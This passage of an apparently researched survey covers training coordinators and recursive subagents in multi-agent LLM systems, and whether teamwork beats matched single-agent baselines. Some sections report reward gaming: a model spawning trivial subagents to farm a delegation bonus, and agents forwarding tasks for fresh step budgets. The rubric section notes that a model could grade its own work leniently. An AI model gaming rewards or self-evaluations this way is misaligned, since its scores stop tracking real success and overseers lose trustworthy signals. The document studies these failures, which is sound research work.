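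The count measures time rather than total work. A fourth subagent that takes 14 steps would raise the total from 41 steps to 55 without adding any critical steps. The count also treats all steps as equally long, although opening a web page may take a second and running a program's tests may take several minutes.

An outside test suggests that K2.5 learned to run many subagents at once better than it learned to save time with them. *SwarmBench* compared several models as coordinators, and K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average. The benchmark also measured speedup, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. K2.5's speedup was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents. Extra subagents save little time if they repeat each other's work or wait for one another.

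### What the swarm achieved

The Kimi Team tested the swarm on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult research questions, and on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from different sources. The WideSearch score, item-level F1, combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. The team also used an internal benchmark designed to reward parallel work.

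| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

The Kimi Team emphasises that the swarm beat the single agent by 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but most of that gain could come from a fresh context, without a second agent. The single agent that scored 60.6 could not clear its context window, and any question on which it ran out of room counted as a failure. The middle figure, 74.9, comes from a single agent that discarded its history whenever the context reached a set size and then carried on. This crude method alone gained 14.3 points, about four fifths of the swarm's advantage.

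The remaining 3.5 points are harder to interpret. Some of the difference may be chance, because the BrowseComp scores come from single runs. The swarm could also do far more work, since its coordinator had 15 steps and each subagent had up to 100. However, the swarm needed substantially fewer critical steps than the agent that discarded its history.

On WideSearch, the Kimi Team averaged four runs, which makes the 6.3-point gain less likely to be chance. But the single agent again had no context management, and without a result for a single agent that had it, we can't tell how much it would have helped. Both problems also apply to the 16.7-point gain on the internal benchmark.

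The evidence on running time is clearer. The Kimi Team measured how long each system took to reach a given WideSearch score. The swarm reached 30% three times as fast as the single agent and 70% about 4.5 times as fast. As the target rose, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's rose much less in absolute terms.

Moonshot's K2.5 could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps on one task. K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, can run 300 subagents at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. Zhang treats these figures as a description of the product, because Moonshot has not published enough about K2.6's training for others to reproduce it. A coordinator that learned to manage 100 subagents may not manage 300 equally well, and Zhang found little research on this. A person checking the work also has a much longer record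 to read when a run includes 4,000 tool calls.

Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives its context window as one million tokens, about four times the length used in the K2.5 tests. A larger window fills up less often, so a single K3 agent may lose less by working alone than K2.5 did. Moonshot still offers the swarm for parallel tasks on its product page, *Kimi AI with K3*. The newest release, K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of K3 that came out on October 23, 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

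### Learning from an expert

Moonshot's scores compare a swarm with a single agent, so they cannot show how much the coordinator's training added. Ruan and colleagues compared a trained coordinator with an untrained one, using a simpler training method, imitation.

In Ruan and colleagues' system, the coordinator can only delegate or finish. It never searches the web or runs a program itself. To delegate, it writes an instruction, selects the background to pass on, and chooses the subagent's tools and underlying model. The researchers recorded about 2,000 runs with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, as coordinator. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, to make the same choice as Gemini at each point in those runs.

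Imitation avoids the problem of dividing a reward, because the coordinator has an expert's action to copy at every step. It also trains the coordinator directly on when to stop, since the recorded runs include the expert's decision to finish. Zhang's survey covered reinforcement learning methods, so this does not contradict its finding.

Training raised the small coordinator's GAIA score from 57.0% to 68.5% (from 94 to 113 of 165 questions), with Gemini 3 Flash as the subagents' model throughout. The average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, and the trained coordinator made 56% more attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore come more from the extra attempts than from better division of the problems. With Gemini as coordinator, the system scored 80%. A model that only copies an expert has no direct way to discover a better division than the expert's.

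### Comparing decisions made from the same history

In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) returned to reinforcement learning and frozen subagents, but evaluated each decision differently during training. Their coordinator proposes one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time, writes a plan showing which subtasks depend on which, and assigns each subtask to a subagent. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The coordinator then reads the results and either proposes another milestone or gives its answer.

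Ordinary training compares complete runs, which may differ in dozens of ways. Liu and colleagues instead go back to one decision in a finished run, keep everything before it, have the coordinator decide again, and run the new version to the end. In the twenty-company search, the coordinator might have found all the annual reports and be about to plan how to extract the figures. One plan could give each subagent four companies, while another gives companies 7 and 15 to the same subagent. Both plans start from the same reports, so if the second succeeds more often, the earlier search cannot be the reason. Chance still affects what happens after the decision.

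The reward for success depends on the amount of evidence as well as the success rate. One success in one run and four successes in four runs are both success rates of 100%, but the second is stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore set the reward to the probability that a decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of runs. One success in one run earns 0.83, four in four earn 0.996, and no successes earn 0.5. A separate reward compares the cost of each decision with the average cost of its alternatives, and another depends on whether the plan is complete and can run.

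When Liu and colleagues replaced the branching runs with independent ones, average scores fell by 3.5 points in mathematics, 4.2 points in research, and 4.2 points in simulated household and shopping tasks. Removing the cost reward lowered scores by at most 1.7 points but increased token costs by 24% to 82%. Rewarding only the final result would therefore have produced a coordinator that was nearly as accurate but considerably more expensive to run.

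The method tries some alternative milestones and plans, which partly shows what would have happened otherwise, but it does not systematically test whether one agent could have done the whole task. It also does not directly reward the coordinator for deciding to stop, so the coordinator learns this only as a by-product. By the end of training, its runs took about 27 steps, compared with 36 under the standard method.

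The coordinator also learned to choose between a cheap, weak subagent and a more expensive, stronger one. During training, the cheap subagent's share of the work rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on the simulated household tasks.

A coordinator trained with fixed subagents might learn habits that suit only those subagents. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a coordinator with subagents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then switching the subagents to the stronger GPT-5-mini without retraining the coordinator. Their system still outscored every method they compared it with on all seven benchmarks, and its GAIA score rose from 20.5% to 45.7%. What the coordinator had learned carried over to new subagents, at least in runs of a few dozen steps.

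## Training the coordinator and its subagents together

Frozen subagents don't improve, so several groups have trained them along with the coordinator. The simplest method uses one model in every role and gives every agent in a run the same reward. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a lead agent and parallel subagents, all using one small model. On WideSearch, the fact-collecting benchmark on which Moonshot tested K2.5, the trained team scored 40.0%. An untrained team using the same base model scored 31.2%, and a single-agent counterpart scored 28.1%.

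A shared reward can reinforce made-up figures whenever the final answer happens to be right. It may also fail to improve performance. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to delegate by imitation and scored 72.5% on BrowseComp. Further training with a shared reward lowered its score to 71.0%, while training only the coordinator instead lowered it to 70.4%.

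Wu and colleagues then had an outside model, given the right answer, label each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Training no longer reinforced harmful reports from successful runs or discouraged helpful reports from failed ones. This version scored 73.5%, only one point above the starting model, which had gained 14.5 points before this stage. Compared with the shared reward, it cut harmful reports from 13.8% to 9.9% of the total and shortened the critical path from 323 steps to 244. The better reports and shorter runs are stronger evidence for judging each report individually than the small gain in accuracy.

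Using one model for every role can also slow learning. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained teams in which three agents answered a mathematics problem and a fourth picked or combined their answers. At one model size, a team with separately trained roles scored 50.9%, a team with one shared model scored 46.5%, and a model that trained and answered alone scored 49.9%. The fourth agent wrote much shorter outputs, and the training method gave those outputs disproportionate influence, so the shared model was slow to learn to solve the problems. But all three answering agents attempted the whole problem, so the experiment tested repetition more than division of work.

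### One model at every node

A recursive agent is a model that can start copies of itself, which can start further copies. In the precise definition given in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each copy has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a new context that begins with the subproblem, and it returns only its answer to the parent. In the twenty-company search, a subagent with four companies could start a copy for each one, and the copy with a Japanese filing could start another to translate it. Developers usually limit the number of levels and the steps each agent may take.

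K2.5 and the earlier system in *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) both have only one level of subagents. In the earlier system, an organizer writes a "fork" tag to send a question to a worker and a "join" tag to collect the answer.

In theory, what a system can solve depends heavily on whether its number of levels can grow with the problem. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a given context size, a system with a fixed number of levels can solve only what a single agent could solve by managing its own context, for instance by summarizing it. An agent that waits for a copy keeps its unfinished work in its own context, so ten waiting agents hold ten contexts' worth of work. With a fixed number of levels, this total is only a fixed multiple of one context. If the number of levels can grow with the problem, the system can solve some problems that would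 otherwise need an exponentially larger context. The proof is about what ideal models could compute and ignores running time, but it fits the K2.5 results, where one agent that discarded its history closed most of the gap with a one-level swarm.

Models that haven't been trained to use recursion use it badly. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) asked the open model DeepSeek v3.2 to find a phrase hidden in a long text. The model found it every time when working alone, 85% of the time with one level of copies of itself, and 70% with two. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds alone to 89 with one level and 345 with two. In one run with two levels, the model ignored the made-up "magic numbers" in the text and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Each condition had only 20 questions, but the increase in time is too large to be due to chance.

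Some models delegate too little and others far too much. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave several models a tool for reading part of a document and another for starting copies of themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 delegated only occasionally, and sometimes passed the entire question to a subagent unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 split documents sensibly but built such large trees of subagents that it used up $300 on a test of 100 questions.

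### A reward for each agent

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model to use recursion by rewarding every agent in the tree for its own task. Their agents act by writing short Python programs. A program can start one copy and wait for its answer, or start several at once. The reward for each agent is

R = s + λ · (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n

Here s is the agent's own success, from 0 to 1, and s₁ to sₙ are the successes of the n subagents it started directly. The weight λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. An agent that starts no subagents gets no bonus. Suppose λ is 0.4, and an agent completes its task after starting three subagents, two of which succeed. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27.

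A program scores the success of a subtask if it can check it, and otherwise a second language model judges it. If neither is available, the method can fall back on the success of the whole run, which is the shared reward again.

Gandhi and colleagues run each task eight times and compare every agent's reward with the average reward of the first agents in the other seven runs. Suppose that average is 0.6 and there is no bonus. A subagent that succeeds in a failed run scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 above average, so training reinforces its work. If the judge catches a subagent inventing figures in a successful run, that subagent scores 0.6 below average.

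An agent can't change the average from the other runs, so the comparison doesn't bias training. But it is imprecise because it is made across whole tasks, so a subagent that looks up one easy fact also scores 0.4 above average. Comparing attempts at the same subtask would be fairer, but the model creates its subtasks as it goes and rarely repeats one.

Training on every agent equally would also give too much weight to the lowest level of a large tree. If a first agent starts five subagents and each of those starts five more, 25 of the 31 agents are at the lowest level. They would get 81% of the weight, and the agent that planned the work would get 3%. Gandhi and colleagues instead give each level the same total weight, which is a third in this example.

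### Subtasks as a curriculum

When a recursive agent delegates parts of a task to copies of itself, it creates easier tasks to train on. Suppose the task is to make an object that takes five stages of crafting. Early in training, the model almost never finishes it, so it would learn very little from a reward for the whole task. But it may delegate a two-stage component to a copy, and the copy may succeed. Both agents are the same model, so training on the copy's success also improves the agent that will later attempt the whole object.

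Gandhi and colleagues tested parts of this design on crafting problems. The full method succeeded on 89% of them after 100 training steps. When every subagent received the first agent's reward instead of its own, success fell to 79%. Removing the equal weighting of levels lowered it to 75%, and removing both features lowered it to 61%. These results are consistent with subtasks working as a curriculum, but separate rewards also assign credit more accurately, and the test does not separate the two effects.

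### Needless delegation

The bonus in the formula depends on the share of subagents that succeed. A bonus based on the number of successes would be easy to exploit. The agent with two successful subagents out of three would earn 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, and could raise that to 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.8 by starting ten more subagents with trivial jobs, such as adding two numbers. Under the actual rule, the ten extra subagents raise the reward only from 1.27 to 1.37, because the share of successes rises from 2/3 to 12/13.

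Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with each version. With the counting bonus, the model learned to start more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary jobs, and training steps took longer and longer. After about 40 steps, its success on the real tasks fell sharply. With the bonus based on the success rate, training stayed stable.

The better rule still rewards an agent for starting one unnecessary subagent. An agent that completes its task alone earns 1, while one that also starts a single trivial subagent earns 1.4, though it gains nothing from starting a second. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only in their long-document tests, to get delegation started, and set λ to zero in their main crafting and web research tests.

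Even with no bonus, an agent can gain by passing its whole task to a copy, which has a fresh allowance of steps. In the web research tests, the judge was therefore told to fail any subagent that kept forwarding nearly the same task without doing useful work, even if its answer was correct. The judge then has to decide whether a delegation is useful. Xu and colleagues describe a similar failure, where the lead agent repeatedly starts subagents without improving the answer. They reduce it by averaging over the agents in each run, so that runs with many subagents do not dominate training.

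### What recursive training achieved

Gandhi and colleagues compared recursive agents with single agents that were also trained with reinforcement learning. The times and step counts in the table cover only tasks on which both kinds of agent had some success.

| Task | Single agent's score | Recursive agent's score | Steps, single and recursive | Seconds, single and recursive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
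| Hard crafting | 0.20 | 0.88 | 252 and 694 | 180 and 73 |
| Long documents | 0.203 | 0.320 | 7 and 62 | 13 and 175 |
| Web research | 0.24 | 0.40 | 5 and 121 | 13 and 233 |

The crafting game resembles Minecraft, but its items and recipes are artificial, so the model cannot rely on prior knowledge of Minecraft. An agent has to look up each recipe and make the intermediate items first. Both agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained only on problems with four to six stages, while the hard problems had seven to nine. On the hard problems, the recursive agents took almost three times as many steps but finished 2.5 times as fast, because they could make separate components at the same time. Across the crafting tests, 84% of their delegations ran in parallel.

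The single agent's low score on the hard problems was not due to a lack of context, which was large enough. But it had to re-read a long history at every step. On the hard problems that both solved, it processed about 8.6 million tokens, compared with 1.2 million for the recursive agents, even though they wrote nearly three times as much new text. Gandhi and colleagues also gave the single agent 25 attempts at each hard problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised its score to only 0.48.

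A small context made the difference larger. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per agent, the single agent solved 24% of the crafting problems overall and none of the hard ones. The recursive agents solved 95% overall and 88% of the hard ones.

The long documents were transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and the questions required information from the whole text. During training, each agent could hold only 32,000 tokens in context, and every document had at least 55,000. The recursive agents learned to divide a transcript into chunks and have a subagent read each one. For a while in the middle of training, the first agent instead tried to print the whole transcript and ran out of context, but it later went back to dividing the text.

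The single agent learned to search for matching words, which was fast but inaccurate. In the final test, its context was large enough to hold the documents, but it had not practiced reading them whole during training. Some of the recursive agents' advantage may therefore come from the context limit during training.

The web research questions were chains of clues, like the earlier example of the manuscript, the library and the architect. Only 1.6% of delegations ran in parallel, and the recursive agents took about 18 times as long as the single agent. They used 28 times as many tokens on the questions both solved. The test had only 50 questions, so the scores of 0.24 and 0.40 mean 12 and 20 right answers, and chance could explain part of that gap.

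The recursive agents adjusted the number of levels to the task. They almost always used one level of subagents for the documents, and up to ten levels for crafting, although training had allowed only six. They did not discover delegation by themselves, since the crafting instructions said that delegating intermediate items was "highly recommended" and the document instructions suggested a chunk size. On a simpler task, finding the one email that answers a question, the recursive agents learned faster at first but ended up no better than the single agent.

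### Agents that write their own standards

Gandhi and colleagues' method needs a verdict on every subtask, which takes many calls to a judge. The verdict is usually just pass or fail and does not show whether the subtask was worth creating. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model do most of this judging itself.

Before a subagent starts, its parent writes a short list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, which nobody can change afterwards. When the subagent finishes, another copy of the same model scores its work against the rubric. A subagent that did not complete its task scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted average of its scores on the criteria.

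For four of the twenty companies, the parent might weight finding every figure in an annual report at 0.5, using the right definition of research spending at 0.3, and naming the sources at 0.2. A subagent that finds every figure and names its sources, but only half meets the definition criterion, scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. If the parent's criteria omit acquisitions, a subagent that ignores the purchase of company 15 can still score 1.

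The model also has to learn to write good rubrics. Rewarding it for high scores would teach it to write lenient rubrics. Lyu and colleagues instead save the state of the game at the moment of delegation and run the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside judge decides which attempts succeeded, and the model earns a reward if its rubric scores the successes above the failures. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so training skips the group.

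A separate reward covers the choice of subtasks. The end points of the delegation tree are the agents that delegated nothing further. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to the fraction of end points beneath it, so a delegation that leads to three of the twelve end points earns 0.25. This discourages tiny handoffs but could encourage very large ones. An agent that passes its entire task to one copy would earn the full reward of 1 if the copy succeeded, because every end point would lie beneath that delegation.

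Lyu and colleagues compared their method with Recursive Agent Optimization on the crafting game and a cooking game in which agents share one kitchen and may need the same knife. All the systems in the table used Qwen3-4B, and the figures are average success rates over three training runs.

| Training method | Crafting | Cooking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Model's own rubrics, with no training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
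| Model's own rubrics, with training in writing them | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus the reward for choosing subtasks | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Learning to write rubrics helped most in the cooking game, where it added 9 points. The reward for choosing subtasks helped only in that game, raising success on the hardest tasks from 5% to 23%, but results varied considerably between training runs.

### Less judgment from outside

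Self-evaluation reduced the number of calls to the outside judge in the cooking game from about 148,000 to 36,000. The judge in both methods was another language model rather than a person, so these experiments lost no human oversight, and a program still checked whether each whole task succeeded. But self-evaluation affects where anyone outside the system could notice a problem. Under Recursive Agent Optimization, an outside verdict determines the reward for every subtask. Under Lyu and colleagues' full method, 16 of every 20 training updates rely on the model's own scores for subtasks, and only two use outside verdicts.

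One model then writes the rubric, does the work and grades it. If it has not learned that an acquisition can lead to double counting, it may leave that out of the rubric, miss it in the filings and overlook it when scoring. Verdicts from an outside judge can correct this only if the judge can recognize the error. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could game its own evaluations, causing its scores to drift away from real success.

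They also tested a reward that needs no outside verdicts and favors rubrics that spread their scores widely. Adding it cut success in the crafting game from 74.8% to 65.8%, below the rate for Recursive Agent Optimization. A rubric can spread scores widely while scoring failed attempts above successful ones, so this version gave the model misleading feedback about its work.

Some evidence suggests that the trained model judges well. When it made two attempts at each subtask in the cooking game and kept the one it scored higher, overall success rose from 65.1% to 67.5%. Using Kimi K3, a much larger model, as the judge gave 67.3%. An untrained model gained nothing from choosing between its own attempts. However, these success rates come from games with clear goals, and they don't measure how often the model gave failed work a high score.

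Rubrics could also help a human overseer. A person can read three criteria much faster than a transcript, and the parent can't adjust the criteria to excuse a poor result because it writes them before the work starts. An analyst who read the rubric for companies 5 to 8 could notice that it omits acquisitions. Developers could use some of the saved judge calls for random checks that compare the model's scores with outside verdicts.

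### Beyond small models and games

In their main tests, Gandhi and colleagues used models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Lyu and colleagues used only the smaller size. A much stronger model might need less help from recursion, and it might also be better at finding loopholes in a judge's instructions or its own rubrics.

The training method may not transfer easily either. Sandlund tried rewards from a judge, as in Recursive Agent Optimization, on a 35-billion-parameter model already trained to divide documents. The results were erratic, and the model settled on simpler strategies that lowered its performance. Sandlund suspects the method needs more computing power and comparisons between attempts at the same subtask.

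Imitation worked better for Sandlund, whose model learned from artificial examples of several strategies, such as repeatedly halving a document or passing a running total from one agent to the next. With only 8,000 tokens per agent, it scored 0.56 on documents of 80,000 tokens, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5.4 reading the whole text. At 160,000 tokens, it scored 0.46 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.56. Each length had 30 questions.

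Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task, so their results do not show whether a model that learns to delegate in a crafting game can also delegate research. Most of their subtasks were also smaller versions of the parent task, such as making one component of an object or reading one chunk of a document. A software project, by contrast, needs different kinds of work, like finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Practice at one may not help much with the others, which would weaken the curriculum.

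Training on long projects would also take a lot of agent time. Eight attempts at a crafting problem take minutes, but eight attempts at a week-long project would take a team of agents eight weeks. Gandhi and colleagues leave open how to train on shorter substitutes that teach the same skills.

Large companies are already training agents to work together on a much bigger scale. In May 2026, Zhang could not determine whether OpenAI was doing this. Sandlund reports that by October OpenAI had disclosed training models for multi-agent work and using 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

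## How much of the gain comes from cooperation rather than extra computation

A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, so a higher score does not by itself show that working together helped. The coordination gain is the difbetween the team's score and the score of agents that have the same resources but do not communicate. Suppose one agent solves 45% of a set of problems and a team of four solves 60%, an improvement of 15 points. If four agents working separately, with the same total number of tokens as the team and a vote at the end, solve 55%, then extra computation accounts for 10 of those points and the coordination gain is 5. If the separate agents solve 62%, the coordination gain is −2, which means that communicating lowered the team's score.

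*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) defines a system as non-communicating if it combines many independent answers by a fixed rule such as a vote, lets one agent work for longer with only its own earlier output to read, or mixes the two. Once a model reads another run's output, even just to pick the best of several answers, the system communicates. By this definition, Kimi K2.5's single agent that discarded its history did not communicate, so the swarm's advantage left to explain on BrowseComp is 3.5 points rather than 17.8. The ideal baseline is the best possible non-communicating method, but nobody can test them all, and a weak baseline makes the gain from coordination look larger than it is.

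### Claude Research

In June 2025, Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that Claude Research, a team of AI agents, outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Claude Opus 4 coordinated the team, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, and the single agent also ran on Opus 4. The figure appears to be relative, so if the single agent scored 40, the team scored 76. In one task, the agents had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The team divided the work among its subagents and found the right answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

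The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic says this extra token use is the main reason such systems work. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

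Epoch AI argues that a single agent could not have used the extra tokens well, because models handle very long contexts badly. That is a good reason to use several contexts, but the agents need not communicate. A short program could give each company on the list to a separate agent and join the answers. The 90.2% figure does not measure how much the coordinator added beyond what such a program, or one agent that clears its own context, could have done with the same tokens.

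### The argument for a single agent

There is also a theoretical case against communication, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out formally. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that reach the last agent in a team. The team writes M on the basis of C, so a standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

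I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof is intuitive. An agent that has C could write the same messages itself, read them, and reach whatever conclusion the team's last agent would have reached. It can therefore do at least as well. It can do better if the messages leave out something that matters, such as company 7's purchase of company 15.

Applying this to real systems requires assuming that the single agent has all the team's information and makes the best possible use of it, however long its context becomes. Both systems must also be allowed the same amount of computation, because otherwise the team may do better just by using more.

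Even if all three premises hold, the theorem is only about information, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to find them, but finding them takes a lot of computation. Exchanging messages is one way for agents to do more computation, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a debate will beat a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

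Theorists also disagree about how much cooperation adds. Anchan and Sen cite a proof by Tang and colleagues that the relative advantage of a multi-agent system grows with the breadth and depth of a task, and without limit as depth increases. Anchan and Sen's own model can favor either a multi-agent system or a single agent.

### When the evidence is split

The first premise fails if agents hold facts that the others lack. Suppose three agents each see one tossed coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing only one or two of the results doesn't help, so no agent can work out the answer, however long it thinks, until it receives messages about the other two coins.

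Agents often pool information badly when each holds only part of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of llama3.1:8b, a small open model, a choice between four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favored a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six criteria that favored the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time. Agents with the same partial views who voted without talking were right only 1% of the time, using nearly as many tokens. Coordination therefore added 17 points, but the team still did worse than random guessing (25%). A single call with all the evidence scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

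All five agents shared all their private information on only 6% of the questions. The messages also made the agents stick with the wrong candidate. When an agent's four peers all named that candidate, it changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 63% when it read messages about unrelated questions instead.

Stronger models pool evidence better. Anthropic split the facts about a choice, such as which of two job candidates to hire, among the four agents in each group. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups running other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

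An agent that can read everything therefore has little to gain from splitting the evidence. Teams have a clearer advantage when no single agent is able or allowed to see all of it. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* otherwise argues against multi-agent designs, but it accepts two such situations, one where an agent has access to privileged information and one where different agents act for different people.

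### When the context is overfull

Tran and Kiela tested the second premise by damaging the text before the model used it. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open model, questions from the MuSiQue benchmark that each required four linked facts, and compared a single agent with a team whose members worked in sequence. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the team did clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar result.

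The single agent stayed ahead of the team under milder kinds of damage, narrowly when Tran and Kiela deleted many tokens, and also when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, however many they added. They conclude that a team helps most when a single line of reasoning has trouble telling relevant information from misleading information, and that length alone is not enough.

Both systems worked from the damaged text, so an ideal single agent would still have done at least as well as the team. The team had an advantage because real models make imperfect use of what they read, whereas the theorem assumes ideal use.

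Random damage only crudely approximates the clutter that builds up over a long run. Anchan and Sen's ledgers are closer to that case, and the divided system did win there, though a single agent that cleared its own context might have done as well.

### What counts as an equal budget

In their main experiment, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers split the budget equally, and a final agent combined their results. Other teams worked on subtasks in parallel or debated. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

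| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully, and the teams may have benefited just from making several calls. Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every larger budget, though debate nearly matched it at 10,000 tokens. Their findings are stronger evidence against passing partial results from one agent to the next than against debate.

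The systems did not have to use all the tokens the limit allowed. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team, yet the team did worse.

The two systems often succeeded on different questions. Of 1,175 questions, both answered 265 correctly, the single agent alone answered 124, and the team alone answered 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent had missed, but it also sometimes led the team away from the question. Choosing the right system for each question would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%, but nobody knows in advance which one to choose.

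A comparison can also equalize something other than thinking tokens. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) puts a hard limit on all the text the agents write, including their messages and tool calls. The team draws on a shared pool, so a subagent with a difficult job can use more than an equal share. The limit counts everything the agents write to coordinate, but not what they read.

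In a debate, reading can be half the cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single answers that use as many tokens as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

To show that a debate among agents adds something beyond extra computation, a researcher should compare it with a vote over single answers that uses at least as many tokens. Five agents debating for two rounds make 10 calls. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which makes 20 answers to read. If an answer takes up half of a call's tokens and the prompt takes up the rest, reading those 20 answers uses as many tokens as 10 more calls. The vote should therefore include at least 20 single answers, whereas counting only what the agents write would give 10. With ten agents, the minimum rises to 65.

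Which system uses more computation can depend on how computation is measured. On hard crafting problems, Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents wrote more text than the single agent but processed far fewer tokens in total.

Time is another resource, and often the one users care about most. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested how well agents running GPT-6.1 Sol could control many robot arms at once. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed 27 to 29 tasks, so teamwork hardly changed what the model could do given enough time. But the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on the median task. At an earlier cutoff, they had completed 22 or 23 tasks, while the single agent had completed 14. For the largest groups of arms, the median task took a single agent 22 hours and a team with a coordinator 5.5 hours.

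### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed the published results of nine studies, covering 516 combinations of team, model and benchmark. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than several independent answers or a single agent on a matched budget. They scored lower on average in all eight studies that allowed this comparison. In the ninth, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, teams scored two points higher.

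The team beat a single answer in 123 cases where the data also allowed a comparison with a set of independent answers. In 53 of those cases, the team had no advantage over the set.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single run had an average accuracy of 0.670. A simple vote among five agents' first answers, taken before any of them had read the others' answers, reached 0.747, so repetition alone added nearly 8 points. After the agents debated for two rounds, accuracy was 0.715. Debate therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points, though comparing it only with the single run would suggest a gain of 4.5.

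That vote beat the debate with only five answers, a quarter of what the formula requires in the worked example. This rules out a coordination gain, because the best method without communication would do at least as well with more compute. If the debate had won, the comparison would have been inconclusive, because the vote used less compute.

Debate can lower accuracy because agents sometimes abandon right answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 20% chance of becoming right and a right agent has a 10% chance of becoming wrong. If 75% of the agents start out right, 5% of all agents become right in the first round (0.25 × 0.2) and 7.5% become wrong (0.75 × 0.1), so accuracy falls to 72.5%. With more rounds it approaches 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. Weaker agents that start below 67% would gain from the same debate. In practice, these chances also depend on how many of the other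 agents are right.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a new test on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The difference in scores could be due to chance, and the test used only llama3.1:8b, so stronger models might give a different result.

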